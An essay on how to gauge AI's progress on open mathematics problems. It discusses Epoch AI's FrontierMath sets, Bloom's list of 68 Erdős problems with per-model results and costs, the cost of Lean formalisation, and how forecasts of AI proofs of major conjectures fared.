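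Prize money is only a rough guide to how hard or interesting a problem is. Erdős offered $500 for the unit distance problem and $100 for settling how fast the Ramsey numbers for triangles grow, yet Bloom counts both as famous. When Bloom chose the hardest and most interesting open problems in August 2026, he included many with large prizes, but he also included many with no prize and left out some with large ones. A prize problem can also be open to an easier reading. For example, OpenAI solved the version of the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force.

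Journal level is more useful when someone estimates it before the solution exists. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes one such estimate. Will Brian contributed a conjecture that he and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to prove. He rated it "Moderately Interesting", meaning that a standard specialist journal would publish the result. After an AI system solved it, he planned to write up the solution for publication, which is consistent with his rating.

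That conjecture comes from Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved questions sorted by significance. *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the set as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions. Models get four attempts at each question, with a limit of a million output tokens per attempt. A program tests the answer, so the question must ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph or a formula.

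Most open problems ask for a general proof and cannot take this form. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, and a program can't confirm that no suitable object exists. Even a perfect system would therefore score only 60% to 90% on a set of 50 problems. The checking programs can also be wrong, and Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their programs might not have recognised correct solutions.

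Benchmarks with known answers also need corrections. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the three easier tiers of the original FrontierMath test and 12 in the hardest tier, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Scores from before and after are not strictly comparable, because a higher score could come from the corrections rather than a better model.

### A list fixed in advance

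Epoch AI's second set, FrontierMath Erdős, avoids several of these weaknesses. Bloom picked 68 problems, about a tenth of those still open on his site, before he knew which ones models would solve in the test. He chose only problems whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each problem is stated in Lean, and a model may prove or disprove the statement.

Epoch AI published results for five models on 1 September 2026. Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Astra also disproved problem 1 in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it cost $405 at the model's actual prices, which was over the budget. At a 3% success rate, they put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000.

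A model with a 4% chance of solving each problem would still solve none of the 68 about one time in 16, so the gap between two solutions and none is weak evidence that Astra was better. Astra's repeat attempts are stronger evidence, because it disproved problem 74 in all six attempts and proved problem 126 in all four.

The repeated attempts also show why a single score can mislead. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each, so one run could easily have missed them. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems and never succeeded. Astra solved a few problems on the list reliably and a few by luck, and the large majority were out of its reach at that price.

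The scores understate the models' mathematical ability because proofs must be written in Lean. OpenAI's written disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model could find a correct argument for one of Bloom's problems and still run out of money before Lean accepted it.

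Bloom's list can also measure progress over time. He estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August. Astra's five would roughly double that total within weeks, though his estimate is rough and the numbers are small. By this measure, AI was improving quickly in the same months that the total on his website rose more slowly than before 2026.

The list will become a worse measure of progress as people use it. Solutions will enter the training data of new models, so solved problems can't be used to compare those models fairly with others. A company could also put thousands of agents on the 63 problems that Astra failed to solve and announce the successes. That would be good for mathematics but would be weak evidence of what a model can do for $300.

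### What people predicted

Predictions are another way to measure pace, because they record how difficult people expected a result to be before it was achieved. Few well-known predictions give both a date and a probability, so we can often estimate only roughly how wrong they were.

Almost every expert expected the unit distance conjecture to be true, but OpenAI announced a disproof in May. Litt called the disproof "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far", as The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports. Three months earlier, according to Rényi Institute's *Terence Tao on the Enduring Relevance of Erdős Problems* (2026), Tao had described the Erdős problems that AI had solved as "easier" ones. Both statements were reasonable at the time, but OpenAI's ten August results came within 73 days of Litt's.

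Some people had been too optimistic about AI's progress. In October 2025 Weil credited GPT-5 with solving ten Erdős problems when it had only looked up the solutions, and Barreto's Christmas announcement of a first AI solution held up for only a few hours. In 2026 most of the errors were too pessimistic. A journalist who began reporting on AI for Quanta Magazine (2026) in the autumn of 2025 expected it to have a limited effect on mathematics, and was surprised by the evidence within months. In August The Decoder judged the remaining Millennium problems to be out of AI's reach, a view that held only until OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement on 8 September.

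Predictions were furthest off for the Riemann hypothesis. Since his student days, Alpöge had expected to work on it decades later, but he finished within six weeks of the first date in his timeline. In October, the number theorist Frank Calegari described OpenAI's theorem about the zeros as one "that no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (quoted by Leech and colleagues). AI proved this partial result first, and the full proof followed 45 days later.

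Epoch AI did better when it launched its open problems in January. Its *FrontierMath* predicted that AI systems would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved, and they did. But this prediction was easy to get right, because "soon" has no deadline and AI had already solved a few Erdős problems by January.

Estimates of what current models can do are often mistaken for forecasts. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the models of the day could solve less than 70% of the original FrontierMath test. Between them, they had solved 57% of it at least once. Newer models have gone well past 70%, but this doesn't contradict the estimate, which covered only the models available at the time.

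A fair way to score forecasts is to collect many, each with a probability, and average the squared errors, so that a lower score is better. Suppose that in January 2026 one person had put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of the year at 1% and another had put it at 20%. Once the proof arrived, their squared errors would be about 0.98 and 0.64. If both had given the same answers about P versus NP and it stayed open, the errors would be 0.0001 and 0.04, and the first person would have the better score. One surprise, however large, cannot show that a person who gave it 1% was a bad forecaster, but repeated surprises in the same direction can.

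Mathematicians can also make predictions by listing what they consider out of reach. *AI and Number Theory* (Shi, 2026) records the problems that workshop participants proposed in May 2026. Its "big problems" section lists those generally thought to be beyond current methods and likely to require new ideas, beginning with whether *n*² + 1 is prime infinitely often. Because the participants wrote the list before any solutions appeared, nobody can remove a problem from it after an AI system solves it. But the list does not give probabilities or rank the problems by difficulty.

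### Are the easy problems going first?

If AI is taking the easy problems first, progress should slow as they run out. The early record fits this. The first Erdős problems AI solved were mostly obscure, and Astra made 172 of its attempts on 56 problems without solving any of them. OpenAI's model failed completely on about nine in ten of the problems it tried in October.

The view is empty if "easy" just means "solved by AI", so it needs a measure of difficulty that predates the solution. Problem 1 on Bloom's list is a good test. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. He called it "perhaps my first serious problem", and it was probably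 the oldest of his questions still open. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

The October release also gives some statistical evidence. Leech and colleagues report that it covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list ranked by AI systems. If OpenAI had posed all 500, the success rate on them would be at least 18%, compared with about 8% on the rest. One would expect the opposite if the least important problems were being solved first. But the AI systems ranked the problems by importance, not difficulty, and OpenAI may have worked harder on the famous ones.

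The November results are the strongest evidence against the simple version of the view. Nobody considered the Riemann hypothesis or VP ≠ VNP easy or neglected, yet AI helped to prove one and proved the other while thousands of lesser problems were still open. The order of difficulty is evidently different for AI than for people. For First Proof's ten questions, too, the time a problem had taken its contributors was a poor guide to whether an AI system could solve it.

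A weaker version of the view is still plausible. AI may first solve the problems that are easiest for AI, which could depend on how much relevant theory exists, how easily a model can test its ideas and how much money a company spends. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Litt thought in January that AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged", or uneven, for a long time. A system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis but fails on most of a list of 4,000 open problems is certainly uneven. But an uneven record does not show that progress will slow, because the next model may easily solve problems that the current one can't. Epoch AI could test this by giving newer models the rest of Bloom's list at the same $300 per problem.
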